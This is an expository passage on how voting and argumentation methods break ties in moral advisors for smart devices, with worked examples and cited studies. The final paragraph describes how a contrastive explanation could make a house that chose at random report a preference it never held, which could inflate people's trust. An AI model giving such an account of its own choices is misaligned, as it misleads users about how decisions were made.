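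With a fixed order, the designer lists the options in advance, and the tied option highest on the list wins. This treats all voters equally but favors some options over others. If the list puts the parents before the police, the house alerts the parents whenever the two tie, regardless of who voted for which.

In a graph, the designer can rank the arguments instead. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare cancelling an attack on a higher-ranked argument with reversing it. When two arguments attack each other, both methods have the same effect. (Their own proposal for an attack on a preferred argument is to ignore the preference instead.)

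A ranking of values also favours some arguments over others, but at least it connects the choice to a reason. Stakeholders can dispute a claim like "legality matters more than autonomy", and the claim applies to other cases. A list that puts one action before another gives them much less to examine.

A casting vote breaks ties by favouring a voter rather than an option. It follows the ranking of one chosen voter, such as a committee's president. This always works, but only because that voter must start with a complete ranking of the options, with no ties. The ranking of stakeholders in the Jiminy advisor plays a similar role, but it fails when the highest-ranked stakeholder's own norms conflict.

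A group can hold the casting vote instead of one person. Bubboloni and Gori allow rules that treat voters within a subcommittee equally but may give subcommittees different powers. Suppose three household members and five outside stakeholders vote on two actions and split four to four. The designer could let the majority of the household decide. The household members would still be equal to one another, but not to the outsiders.

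*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) relaxes anonymity for votes between two options, requiring only that every voter have equal influence, measured by how often a change in that voter's ballot would change the result. Even so, no rule for two, four or eight voters can meet this requirement and also be neutral and resolute. An advisor whose only voters are the user and the law therefore cannot avoid favouring someone or something.

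### Sharing the favours among the options

A voting rule can also give up less neutrality than a fixed order does. Ozkes and Sanver propose "consequential neutrality", which requires every option to win under the same number of possible sets of ballots.

When two voters choose among alerting the parents, alerting the police and doing nothing, a shared first choice wins. If their first choices differ, a circular order breaks the tie: alerting the parents beats alerting the police, alerting the police beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats alerting the parents. This rule is anonymous, efficient and resolute, and each action wins equally often over all possible ballots. It is not neutral, because swapping the parents and the police on both ballots does not always swap them in the result.

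This is fairer than a fixed order if all the disputes are equally common. But if the stakeholders only disagree about whether to alert the parents or the police, alerting the parents wins every time, just as it would under a fixed order. The designer also had to choose the direction of the circle arbitrarily.

### Applying a second rule

A voting procedure can also break ties by applying a second rule to the tied options. Ozkes and Sanver study a version of plurality that keeps only the options with the most first places, recounts the ballots among them, and repeats this until nothing changes. For five voters and three options, it breaks every tie. If the first count is two, two and one, the option with one vote drops out, and that voter's next choice decides between the other two.

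Repeated plurality does not help three voters with three different first choices, because no option drops out. Ozkes and Sanver prove that any anonymous, neutral and efficient rule must sometimes produce a k-way tie if k divides the number of voters and does not exceed the number of options. With six voters and four options, any such rule must therefore produce two-way ties for some sets of votes and three-way ties for others. Repeated plurality produces no other sizes of tie, so it never leaves all four options tied in this example.

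Sports competitions use long series of tie-breaking rules. Football leagues compare goal difference, goals scored and results between the tied teams, and may still have to draw lots. Feys proves that no statistic from the matches can separate three teams that beat one another in a ring (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) by the same margin and have identical results against everyone else. Every reasonable rule that always produces a complete ranking makes the distinctions that the data support and orders the remaining ties arbitrarily.

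The second procedure can also be another vote. In the United States presidential election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college, so the House of Representatives had to choose. It elected Jefferson in the 36th round of voting, after 35 rounds without a majority. The Twelfth Amendment then changed the procedure. A machine may not have time for that many rounds, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts and a rule for what to do if they all fail.

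Argumentation can break ties similarly, by comparing the preferred extensions on another feature of the graph, such as their spare attacks. Second choices in a vote are usually better evidence than spare attacks because they reflect what the voters want.

### Following every way of breaking the tie

A tie can also occur halfway through a count. Under the single transferable vote, two options may tie for the fewest first places, and the result can depend on which of them drops out. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, give an example with seven voters:

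- Three voters rank the options *c*, *b*, *a*.
- Two voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c*.
- Two voters rank them *b*, *a*, *c*.

In the first round, *a* and *b* tie for last place with two votes each. If *a* drops out, its votes go to *b*, which beats *c* four to three. If *b* drops out, its votes go to *a*, which beats *c* by the same margin. Under parallel-universe tie-breaking, an option is a winner if at least one way of breaking the earlier ties would make it win, so *a* and *b* are tied as winners.

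Removing both *a* and *b* at once would be simpler, but then *c* would win, although four of the seven voters rank it last. Freeman and colleagues also show that this result is unstable. If each voter became a thousand voters with the same ballot, *c* would still win. But if one of those seven thousand people changed their first choice, *a* and *b* might no longer tie for last place, and *c* would then lose by about a thousand votes. Freeman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, following every path is the only way to avoid such jumps for rules that rarely tie.

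The same issue arises when officials check real elections. *Counting by the Book* (2026), on verifying Alaska's ranked-choice elections, gives a seven-ballot example in which the winner depends on which of two tied candidates is eliminated. Its specification includes both possible eliminations, so it accepts either winner as correct, provided that the corresponding opponent was eliminated first.

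Parallel-universe tie-breaking identifies the options that are really tied but, despite its name, leaves the choice between them to another method. A program that lists the preferred extensions of a graph does something similar. When it reaches an unresolved mutual attack, it can accept one side on one path and the other side on another, then follow the consequences of each to the next conflict. An option that wins on at least one path corresponds to a credulously accepted argument, meaning one that belongs to at least one extension.

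The search can take as much computation as it does in a graph. Freeman and colleagues note that finding all the parallel-universe winners is NP-hard for the single transferable vote and several other rules.

### Keeping both symmetries wherever possible

Since no method can avoid ties everywhere, Xia (2022) looks for one that violates anonymity or neutrality only when it must. For some sets of ballots, every choice among the tied options violates one of them. A "most equitable" tie-breaking method preserves both for all other sets of ballots. Xia proves that such a method exists for any anonymous and neutral rule in the common types of election. According to *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024), a most equitable method is the best choice whatever one assumes about how people vote, and a program can find one efficiently if voters rank all the options.

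An example from Ozkes and Sanver shows how this differs from simply applying a second rule. Suppose the law ranks alerting the police first, alerting the parents second and doing nothing third, and the user ranks them in the opposite order. Under the Borda rule, a first place is worth two points and a second place one, so every action gets two points. Applying plurality next eliminates alerting the parents, which nobody ranks first, but leaves alerting the police and doing nothing tied.

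But swapping "alert the police" and "do nothing" on both ballots produces the same pair of ballots. Alerting the parents is the only option that keeps its place under this swap, so a most equitable rule for breaking Borda ties has to choose it. In this case the symmetry leads to a sensible compromise, which the second rule had eliminated.

The Borda rule can leave alerting the parents and alerting the police tied if both stakeholders rank doing nothing last and disagree only about whom to alert. Every way of choosing between the two then breaks a symmetry. If the Borda rule had not already excluded doing nothing, it would be the only symmetrical choice, even though both stakeholders like it least.

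The method also needs information that most argumentation graphs lack. When three arguments for three actions all attack one another, the graph does not show whether one action is everybody's second choice. Swapping any two of the arguments leaves the attacks unchanged, so the method cannot identify one action as the compromise.

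## Voting on the arguments themselves

Participants can also vote on the arguments instead of the actions. Everyone sees the same graph, each participant picks one extension of it, and a rule combines the picks into a collective position. This suits people who have heard the same arguments and disagree only about which to accept, such as jurors at the end of a trial. However, the collective position may not itself be an extension.

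### A majority with no answer to an objection

A participant who picks an extension accepts the arguments in it, rejects the arguments it attacks, and is undecided about all other arguments.

At level three, the smart-speaker case has three preferred extensions. Suppose the law, the manufacturer and the user each pick the one that contains their own recommendation from level one:

| Argument | Law | Manufacturer | User | Majority |
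|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: comply with the law | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A2: protect privacy | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A3: report the threat | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| A4: the manufacturer does business in Norway | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A5: collect data without permission | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| A6: comply with the GDPR | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |

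The majority accepts A3, A4 and A6. These arguments do not attack one another, but together they are not admissible, because A2 attacks A3 and none of them attacks A2. The only arguments that attack A2 are A1 and A5, one from the law and one from the manufacturer, and the majority rejects both. The speaker would therefore report the threat without answering the objection that it should protect its user's privacy.

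One possible repair is to choose the extension with the fewest differences from the participants' picks, counted argument by argument and added up over all the picks. The law's extension differs from the manufacturer's and the user's on three arguments each, for a total of six. The other two extensions each have a total of seven, because they differ from each other on four arguments. The law's extension is therefore the closest, so the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. The Jiminy advisor gives the same recommendation at level four, but only after ranking the stakeholders. However, the repair makes complying with the law part of the collective position although two of the three participants reject it.

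### Agreement on the verdict but not on the reasons

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine people's opinions on logically related questions. *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) traces it to a puzzle in jurisprudence called the doctrinal paradox. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, a second finds a contract but no breach, and a third finds a breach but no contract. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but two of the three judges hold that the defendant is not liable. The discursive dilemma is the general problem that majority opinions can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent.

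The same pattern appears in a graph when an argument has two independent objections. Suppose a smart home has an argument for calling the police about marijuana smoke. One objection is that the sensor is unreliable, and another is that the use was medical. Each objection has a counterargument, and the objection and its counterargument attack each other. Three participants then vote:

| Argument | First participant | Second participant | Third participant | Majority |
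|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is unreliable | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The use was medical | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Call the police | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The majority rejects both objections to the call but also rejects the call itself. A committee can avoid this inconsistency with either of two democratic procedures. If it votes only on the call, the house does not call. If it votes only on the objections and works out the consequences, the house calls.

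In the smart-speaker graph, it is unclear which arguments the participants should vote on first. The privacy argument and the argument for complying with the law attack each other, so neither is a premise for the other. The designer would have to choose the order, and that order could decide the outcome.

### What a vote on each argument guarantees

Rahwan and Tohmé proposed the argument-wise plurality rule in 2010. For each argument, participants vote to accept it, reject it or remain undecided, and the verdict with the most votes wins. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014), Awad, Booth and colleagues extend that work and show that the rule treats all participants alike and all arguments alike, never returns a verdict that nobody voted for, and never drops a winning verdict because it gains support. However, the rule does not guarantee a complete extension.

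It does guarantee that the group never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Suppose A attacks B and the group accepts both. Everyone who accepts A rejects B, and everyone who accepts B rejects A. This gives a chain of comparisons:

1. More participants accept A than reject it, because the group accepts A.
2. At least as many reject A as accept B.
3. More participants accept B than reject it, because the group accepts B.
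4. At least as many reject B as accept A.

It follows that more participants accept A than accept A, which is impossible.

If every participant picks a stable extension, the only error the group can still make is to reject an argument without accepting any of its attackers. This happens to A1 and A2 in the smart-speaker vote. If participants may be undecided, the group can also accept an argument while remaining undecided about an objection to it. For example, suppose seven people vote on the police call. Three reject both objections and accept the call. Two accept that the sensor is unreliable, are undecided about medical use, and reject the call. The last two reject the claim about the sensor but are undecided about both medical use and the call. The group then accepts the call, with three votes for, two against and two undecided, even though four of the seven are undecided about medical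 use.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Awad and colleagues prove several impossibility results, including one that applies to ties. Suppose the arguments for alerting the parents and alerting the police attack each other, and both attack a third argument, for doing nothing. Half the participants pick the parents and half pick the police, so everyone rejects doing nothing. A rule that treats participants alike and arguments alike must give the parents and the police the same verdict. It cannot accept both, because they conflict. If it accepts neither, it cannot reject the argument for doing nothing, because a complete extension rejects an argument only if it accepts one of its attackers. The rule must therefore treat participants or arguments unequally, return something other than a complete extension, or fail to reject an argument that everyone rejects.

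This is worse than an ordinary tied vote because the participants' disagreement about whom to alert means the group cannot even conclude that the house should alert someone. The disjunctive reading of the two extensions would have kept that conclusion, but nobody can vote for "the parents or the police" because the graph contains no argument for it.

An odd number of participants prevents this deadlock, but not others. In the vote on the police call, there are three arguments, the call and two objections to it. A different participant accepts each one, and the other two reject it. A rule that treats all participants equally and all arguments equally must therefore give all three arguments the same verdict. It cannot accept them all, because the objections attack the call, and it cannot reject them all, because rejecting the call requires an accepted objection. The only consistent verdict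 is "undecided", for which nobody voted. Awad and colleagues extend this result to any number of participants divisible by three.

They also identify graphs on which argument-wise plurality is safe, as long as no vote is tied. One condition is that each argument has at most one attacker about which a participant could be undecided. A graph that contains only the arguments for alerting the parents and alerting the police meets this condition, so an odd number of participants who each pick one of its two preferred extensions will always choose one of the actions. The condition fails when three actions exclude one another, because each argument then has two attackers. If three participants pick three different actions, the group rejects every action by two votes to one. A program that receives only the result would treat this three-way tie as a decision against all three actions.

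### Accepting only what nobody rejects

In *On judgment aggregation in abstract argumentation* (2011), Caminada and Pigozzi propose three rules for groups whose members must all be able to defend the result. Under these rules, the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects or rejects one that a member accepts, so that no member is committed to a judgment that conflicts with their own.

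The rules build the collective position in stages:

- The sceptical rule starts with the verdicts on which everyone agrees and treats all other arguments as undecided. It then withdraws any acceptance or rejection that the remaining verdicts do not support.
- The credulous rule starts with more. It accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. It then withdraws unsupported verdicts in the same way.
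- The super-credulous rule continues from the credulous result and adds the verdicts that follow from it, until the result is a complete extension.

In the smart-speaker case, the law, the manufacturer and the user agree only on A4. Every other argument has at least one member for it and one against it, so all three rules return {A4}. The group concludes that the manufacturer does business in Norway, but it recommends no action.

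The outcome is more surprising if the user drops out. The law and the manufacturer both accept reporting the threat (A3) and reject protecting privacy (A2), so the sceptical rule starts by accepting A3 and A4 and rejecting A2. But rejecting A2 requires an accepted argument against it. The law relies on A1 and the manufacturer on A5, and each rejects the other's argument, so the rule withdraws the rejection of A2. It then withdraws the acceptance of A3, because A2 attacks A3. The result is again {A4}, although both members wanted to report the threat. As with floating conclusions, the members' agreement on an action does not count unless they also agree on the reason for it.

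| Members and their picks | Sceptical | Credulous | Super-credulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, manufacturer and user | {A4} | {A4} | {A4} |
| Law and manufacturer | {A4} | {A4} | {A4} |
| Law, and a member undecided about everything except A4 | {A4} | {A1, A3, A4, A6} | {A1, A3, A4, A6} |

The last row shows when the credulous rules help. They treat an undecided member as an abstention, whereas the sceptical rule treats one as a veto. None of the three rules can settle a real dispute. If two members accept arguments that attack each other, each rejects what the other accepts, and the rules leave both arguments undecided. The rules find what the members can jointly defend, but they don't break a tie between actions.

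### Which result do people prefer?

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) asked 400 US residents whether they would rather have a majority decision that some group members oppose or an undecided verdict that contradicts nobody. The researchers recruited the participants online in 2015 and paid them 25 cents each.

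Each participant read six stories about a committee of ten. In one, a government committee considers whether to stock up on flu medicine because an expert has warned of a pandemic. Journalists claim that the expert has a financial interest in the companies that make the medicine, and his employer denies it. Six members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. The participant then chose whether the committee should conclude that the government should buy the medicine, as plurality implies, or declare itself undecided, as the rules of Caminada and Pigozzi imply. An undecided committee would postpone the decision or pass it to someone else.

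The experiment varied three things. The committees split six to four for half the participants and nine to one for the other half. Three of the six stories involved harm to a particular person, such as a three-match ban for a footballer. Some participants also read an additional sentence, which either reminded them of the consequences, told them that every member would have to defend the decision, or told them that every member would share responsibility for a mistake.

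Participants favoured the plurality result in 64% of their answers. This preference was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions, and participants did not significantly prefer the undecided verdict in any of them. They were more cautious when the decision would harm someone, choosing the plurality result in 59% of those cases and 68% of the others. They were also more cautious about narrow majorities, choosing the plurality result 58% of the time when the committee split six to four. The paper gives 64% for the nine-to-one split, but this must be a misprint, because the overall figure could not then also be 64%. The paper's statistical analysis implies about 70%.

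The additional sentences made no significant difference. This counts against the main argument for the cautious rules, which is that people want a result they can all defend. Awad and colleagues suggest that defending indecision is also unpleasant. Let *D*₀ be the unpleasantness for a member of defending a decision the member opposed, and *D*ᵤ the unpleasantness of defending an undecided verdict. With *N* members and a minority of *m*, the total unpleasantness is *m* × *D*₀ for a decision and *N* × *D*ᵤ for indecision. A decision is therefore less unpleasant overall when *D*ᵤ is greater than (*m*/*N*) × *D*₀. For a six-to-four split, this holds if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending a decision one opposed. For a nine-to-one split, the threshold is 10%.

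The findings give only limited guidance for a moral advisor. Participants hesitated between the two results when the vote was close and a person could be harmed, as in the case of calling the police on a teenager. The undecided committees could also hand the decision to someone else, which a machine often cannot do. Every committee split into two camps, each with a consistent view, so the experiment does not show what people think of a majority verdict that has no answer to an objection, as in the smart-speaker case. Awad and colleagues present their findings as evidence about the principles behind the rules, not about the rules as a whole.

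### Gaining by misreporting

So far the participants have reported their positions honestly. Whether they have a reason to do so depends on the rule and on what they want.

Suppose the group deciding whether to call the police votes only on the two objections and derives the answer from the results. Both objections fail by two votes to one, so the house calls the police. The first participant opposes the call because they think the sensor is unreliable, but they do not believe that the use was medical. By falsely claiming to believe that it was, they give the second objection a majority and stop the call. The false report is a consistent extension, so nobody can detect the lie by examining it.

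Separate majority votes on every argument are harder to exploit. Suppose the number of participants is odd, none of them is undecided, and each wants the group to share their view on as many arguments as possible. A vote on one argument then has no effect on any other, and an extra vote for a verdict can only help it, so participants gain nothing by lying. But this rule can return an inadmissible set. Repairing the result lets votes on one argument affect the verdict on another, which may give participants a reason to lie.

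Under the sceptical rule, a lie can benefit everyone. When the law and the manufacturer report honestly, the result is {A4}. If we count "undecided" as a disagreement, this differs from the manufacturer's true position on five of the six arguments. If the manufacturer instead pretends to share the law's position, the result is the law's extension, which differs from the manufacturer's true position on only three. The speaker then reports the threat, as both wanted. The honest result was therefore inefficient, since the law's extension was better for both. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) considers efficiency and resistance to manipulation together for this kind of group decision.

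The cautious rules make it easier for a participant to prevent a recommendation, because the participant can block any argument by picking an extension that rejects it. A manufacturer whose product works best without moral constraints might do this often.

Stakeholders who supply the norms as well as the votes can also change the graph. Under the rule that chooses the extension closest to all the picks, the law's extension wins with a total distance of six, against seven for each of the other two. If the manufacturer adds two norms restating that the speaker should comply with the law, each produces a copy of A1 with the same attacks. The law's extension accepts both copies and the other two reject them, so the law's extension now differs from each of the others on five arguments instead of three. Its total rises to ten, while the totals of the other two rise to nine. The law's extension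 no longer wins because the manufacturer repeated the law's own argument, and the manufacturer's preferred extension is tied for first place.

A designer could count repeated norms only once, but someone would have to decide when two norms mean the same thing. It would be safer to settle the list of arguments before anyone knows which rule will combine the votes.

### Merging the graphs

Participants may disagree about the attacks as well as which arguments to accept. One stakeholder may think that protecting privacy rules out reporting a threat, while another sees no conflict. The group can then merge the participants' graphs before looking for extensions, for example by keeping every attack that a majority recognises. According to Awad and colleagues' 2014 paper, Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari studied majority votes and other rules for combining attacks, and Coste-Marquis and co-authors studied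 how to merge whole graphs. In 2019, Chen and Endriss studied which properties a merger preserves.

If no participant sees a conflict within a set of arguments, it is easy to keep the merged graph free of conflict within that set too. The graph only has to exclude attacks that no participant recognises.

Defence is more easily lost in a merger. Suppose three participants accept the argument for reporting a threat and recognise the same objection to it. Each thinks a different reply defeats the objection, one citing the law, another the scale of the danger and the third the user's consent. In each participant's graph, the argument for reporting and the three replies together form an admissible set. A majority merger keeps the objection, which all three recognise, but drops each reply's attack on it, because only one participant supports each attack. The merged graph therefore leaves the argument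 for reporting undefended, although every participant thought it had a defence.

Keeping every attack that anyone recognises would prevent this, because a set that is admissible in every participant's graph would stay admissible in the merged graph. Any attack on the set comes from some participant's graph, and the set's counterattack in that graph is also in the merged graph. However, a single participant can then create a tie by claiming that two arguments attack each other.

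Merging can also remove recommendations that every participant had. Suppose the participants agree on the arguments A, B and C but recognise different attacks:

| Participant | Attacks | Only extension |
|---|---|---|
| First | A attacks B, B attacks C | {A, C} |
| Second | B attacks C, C attacks A | {A, B} |
| Third | C attacks A, A attacks B | {B, C} |
| Majority | A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A | {} |

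Each participant's graph is a chain and has one clear answer. But each of the three attacks has two supporters, so the merged graph includes all three and becomes the three-argument cycle, whose only preferred extension is empty. This is the same pattern as a Condorcet cycle, except that the majorities are for attacks instead of preferences.

The stakeholders of a Jiminy advisor could vote in this way on the table of contraries. This would give them a say in the table, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of ties. At level two of the smart-speaker case, for example, if a majority voted to make the conflict between the law's and the manufacturer's arguments mutual, complying with the law would become a third option.

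### Weakening the statements until they fit

All these methods take the participants' statements as fixed. Another approach revises them to remove the conflict. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) does this for simple rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

In one example, a police robot detects a child smoking in a supermarket where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity. Another's is to alert the parents if a child is responsible. The stakeholders agree that the robot should not do both. The second rule is more specific, so the algorithm treats it as an exception to the first, following the legal principle that specific laws override general ones. It changes the first rule to "if there is an illegal activity and the person is an adult, call the police". The rules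 no longer conflict, and the robot alerts the parents.

Ozaki and colleagues define a common ground by six conditions. The revised rules must be coherent, and if the original rules were coherent, they must stay unchanged. No revised rule may directly oppose a stakeholder's rule. Every revised rule must follow from a rule that some stakeholder supplied, and some version of every stakeholder's rule must survive. The sixth condition excludes irrelevant exceptions. Without it, the algorithm could remove the conflict by telling the robot to call the police only when its battery is low.

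A common ground always exists, and a program can find it efficiently, if the rules contain no redundancy or cycles and every conflict between them can be resolved by an exception. Ozaki and colleagues show that a common ground may not exist if any of these three requirements is dropped. The third requirement excludes the central case of a tie. If one stakeholder's rule is to call the police about illegal activity, and the other's is to alert the parents about it, the two rules have the same condition, so neither is more specific and there is no exception to add. The method can resolve disagreements that arise because someone stated a rule too broadly, which may well be common, but not disagreements between people who meant their rules exactly as stated.

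George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, extend the idea from rules to preference statements. Their example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose which of two groups to save from a car accident. One participant would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another prefers the reverse. A weaker statement between the two is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. The first participant's preference implies this statement. The second participant can accept it too, because they may have chosen the other group for the sake of the dogs.

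When the original statements conflict, their algorithm finds every middle ground by going through all the statements the language can express. It keeps those that have substantial content, follow from at least one stakeholder's statements, and are consistent with each individual statement of every stakeholder. The middle grounds are the largest sets of these statements that are consistent together.

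A middle ground must be consistent with every individual statement, so it can never settle the original choice. Any ranking of the two groups, including a tie, contradicts at least one participant. The compromise determines what the car should do in a similar accident without dogs, but not in the accident that started the dispute. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision, and describe it as a first step towards understanding and resolving a conflict.

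A dispute may also have no middle ground, or more than one. George and Ozaki prove that two middle grounds for the same dispute are either equivalent or inconsistent with each other. Stakeholders therefore cannot adopt several non-equivalent middle grounds together, and have to choose between these compromises instead of between their original positions.

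## What an explanation can show when two actions are equally justified

Both voting and argumentation can leave actions tied, so ties are no reason to prefer one method to the other. In their 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues argue that for argumentation the disadvantage of ties "is balanced against the advantage of easy access to explanations". An explanation would make up for a tie only if it showed why the machine chose one of the tied actions over the other.

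People may also have a legal right to an explanation. Liao and colleagues (2019) point out that the GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They add that a regulator may be able to follow a formal proof, but such a proof does not explain a decision to ordinary people.

### Explaining both sides

To explain an action, the program first derives it from norms and facts. It then lists each argument that attacks this derivation, along with an accepted argument that defeats it. If someone questions one of these counterarguments, the program can defend it in the same way.

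Liao and colleagues (2019) explain why the house that detects marijuana smoke should call the police. The same steps, applied to the other preferred extension, explain why it should not.

| | Call the police | Do not call the police |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | A minor who smokes marijuana does something illegal, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and the police should then stay out |
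| Replies to attackers | The law's argument defeats those of the parents and the manufacturer, and the observation of recreational use defeats the child's | The parents' argument defeats the law's |

Both explanations are complete. The one for calling the police needs more replies because the law's argument has more attackers, but this does not make it stronger or weaker.

Some of the replies are better than others. The reply to the child is an observation that no argument attacks. The reply to the parents is the law's argument, which is the one that needed defending. The parents could fairly object that this is circular, because the house rejects their argument on the grounds that it accepts the law's, and can accept the law's only because it rejects theirs. The explanation for not calling is circular in the same way.

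If the graph contains only two arguments that attack each other, the explanation is entirely circular. The house may alert the parents because the argument for doing so defeats its only attacker, the argument for alerting the police. The explanation for alerting the police is the same, with "parents" and "police" swapped. Any method that uses only the attacks will produce such a pair, so neither explanation can show why the house chose one action over the other.

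A program could at least mark which replies are circular. For an argument in the grounded extension, the replies always trace back to arguments that nothing attacks. If the parents learned that the only reply to their argument was the one it already attacks, they would know that nobody had refuted it.

### Explaining the selection

The parents want to know how the house chose one action when two positions were acceptable. The answer is whatever broke the tie, such as a ranking of values, a ranking of stakeholders or a coin toss.

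Part of the explanation in Liao and colleagues (2019) is that the house selected the extension that does best on the values under the democratic rule, which compares the highest value on each side. The explanation has to include the rule as well as the ranking, because the elitist rule leaves a tie under the same ranking.

In the smart-speaker case, Liao and colleagues (2023) explain that the speaker should comply with the law because nothing defeats the argument for doing so. This holds only after the advisor has ranked the stakeholders, so they also cite the two norms that removed the defeats. One can trace the rankings back to facts about the speaker, but no further, because the advisor is given its ranking norms. If the user asks why a threat should give the law priority, only the people who wrote the norm can answer.

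If the house tosses a coin, it can explain that the two actions were equally justified and that the toss came out for alerting the parents. This may justify using a coin, but it gives no reason to prefer alerting the parents to alerting the police. If the house gave only the derivation of "alert the parents", every statement in it could be true, but the listener would wrongly conclude that the derivation had determined the choice.

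### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often mean why it happened rather than something else. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by focusing on the differences between what happened, called the fact, and the alternative, called the foil.

Both papers on the Jiminy advisor recommend contrastive explanations. The 2019 paper proposes comparing the selected extension with the candidates that did worse. The 2023 paper proposes presenting each extension's recommendation as a possibility and explaining why one of them survived. In the smart-speaker case, the explanation depends on which alternative is being compared. The speaker complies with the law rather than protecting privacy because the threat gives the law priority over the user. It complies rather than collecting data without permission because the law outranks the manufacturer when a device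 collects user data.

This seems the right way to explain a broken tie, since it directs attention to the selection between the two actions. But it works only if the explanation includes that selection, and a contrastive explanation built from the attacks alone leaves it out.

Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, define such an explanation as the overlap between what supports the fact and what rules out the foil. For a fact *A* that belongs to at least one extension and a foil *B* that is missing from at least one, the definition uses two sets:

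- *Defending*(*A*, *E*) contains the members of *E* that defend *A*, directly or through other arguments, where *E* is an extension that contains *A*.
- *NoDefence*(*B*) contains the direct and indirect attackers of *B* against which some extension without *B* offers no defence.

The explanation of "*A* rather than *B*" is *Defending*(*A*, *E*) ∩ *NoDefence*(*B*).

Suppose the graph contains only two arguments, *A* for alerting the parents and *B* for alerting the police. *A* defends itself by attacking *B*, so *Defending*(*A*, {*A*}) = {*A*}. *A* is also the only attacker of *B*, and the extension {*A*} doesn't defend *B* against it, so *NoDefence*(*B*) = {*A*}. Both sets contain only *A*, so the explanation for why the house alerts the parents rather than the police is the argument for alerting the parents. If the house alerted the police instead, the explanation would be the argument for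 alerting the police.

Borg and Bex consider an explanation more meaningful if the two sets overlap, because otherwise the program can only return two separate explanations. Both answers about the parents and the police meet this condition, but neither gives a reason for the choice.

Their main example, adapted from a Dutch police system that helps identify fraudulent web shops, has the same problem. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and if the shop's web address is also suspicious, the shop counts as fraudulent. A customer can stop the investigation by retracting the complaint, unless the police know the shop's owner. The claim that the customer has retracted the complaint and the claim that no retraction is possible attack each other. A similar dispute concerns the shop's registration with the chamber of commerce.

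This graph has four preferred extensions, and the shop is fraudulent in only one of them. The definitions produce one explanation that the shop is fraudulent because no retraction is possible, and another that it is not fraudulent because the customer retracted the complaint. A shop owner who received only one explanation would think the police had settled the dispute.

### Explaining why two options are level

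When arguments have numerical strengths, an explanation can show why two actions are tied. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, work with graphs in which arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. They explain the difference in strength between two arguments by assigning a share of it to every other argument. An argument that affects both equally gets a share of zero.

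In their example, a program has to classify an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra", which gets a strength of 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one feature for them and one against, and both get 0.5. Yin and colleagues discuss why the program prefers zebra to horse (the stripes) and zebra to tiger (the diet). One of their methods, which removes a feature and measures how the gap changes, also works for the tie between horse and tiger:

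| Features in the graph | Horse | Tiger | Horse minus tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and diet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diet only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stripes only | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Adding the stripes lowers the horse's lead by 0.5, and adding the diet raises it by 0.5, so the two effects cancel out. This explains well why the options are tied. If the program then had to choose and picked "horse", the scores would not explain that choice.

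### How people judge contrastive explanations

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested contrastive explanations on people. The agents in the study choose actions from a tree of goals and plans rather than from an argumentation graph. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. After Winikoff excluded inattentive and inconsistent participants, 104 of the 161 responses remained.

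On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. But participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two.

Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, participants who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received none. Liao and colleagues (2023) expect the higher levels of their procedure to give more comprehensive explanations because those levels include more arguments, but these results suggest that people may not find longer explanations more convincing.

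A contrastive explanation can also use the wrong foil. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had not considered tossing, and recommends letting users name the alternative. When two actions are tied, the one not chosen is an obvious foil. Borg and Bex use an argument's direct attackers as foils when the user names none, which gives the right alternative in the parents-and-police graph.

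Winikoff's method would be misleading if an agent had chosen at random, because it treats the agent's choice among available options as evidence that the agent valued that option more. For example, an agent that used its own staff card to get coffee, rather than a colleague's, explains that it had its own card and preferred to use it. A house that had chosen at random would therefore report a preference it never had, and people might trust the house more as a result.

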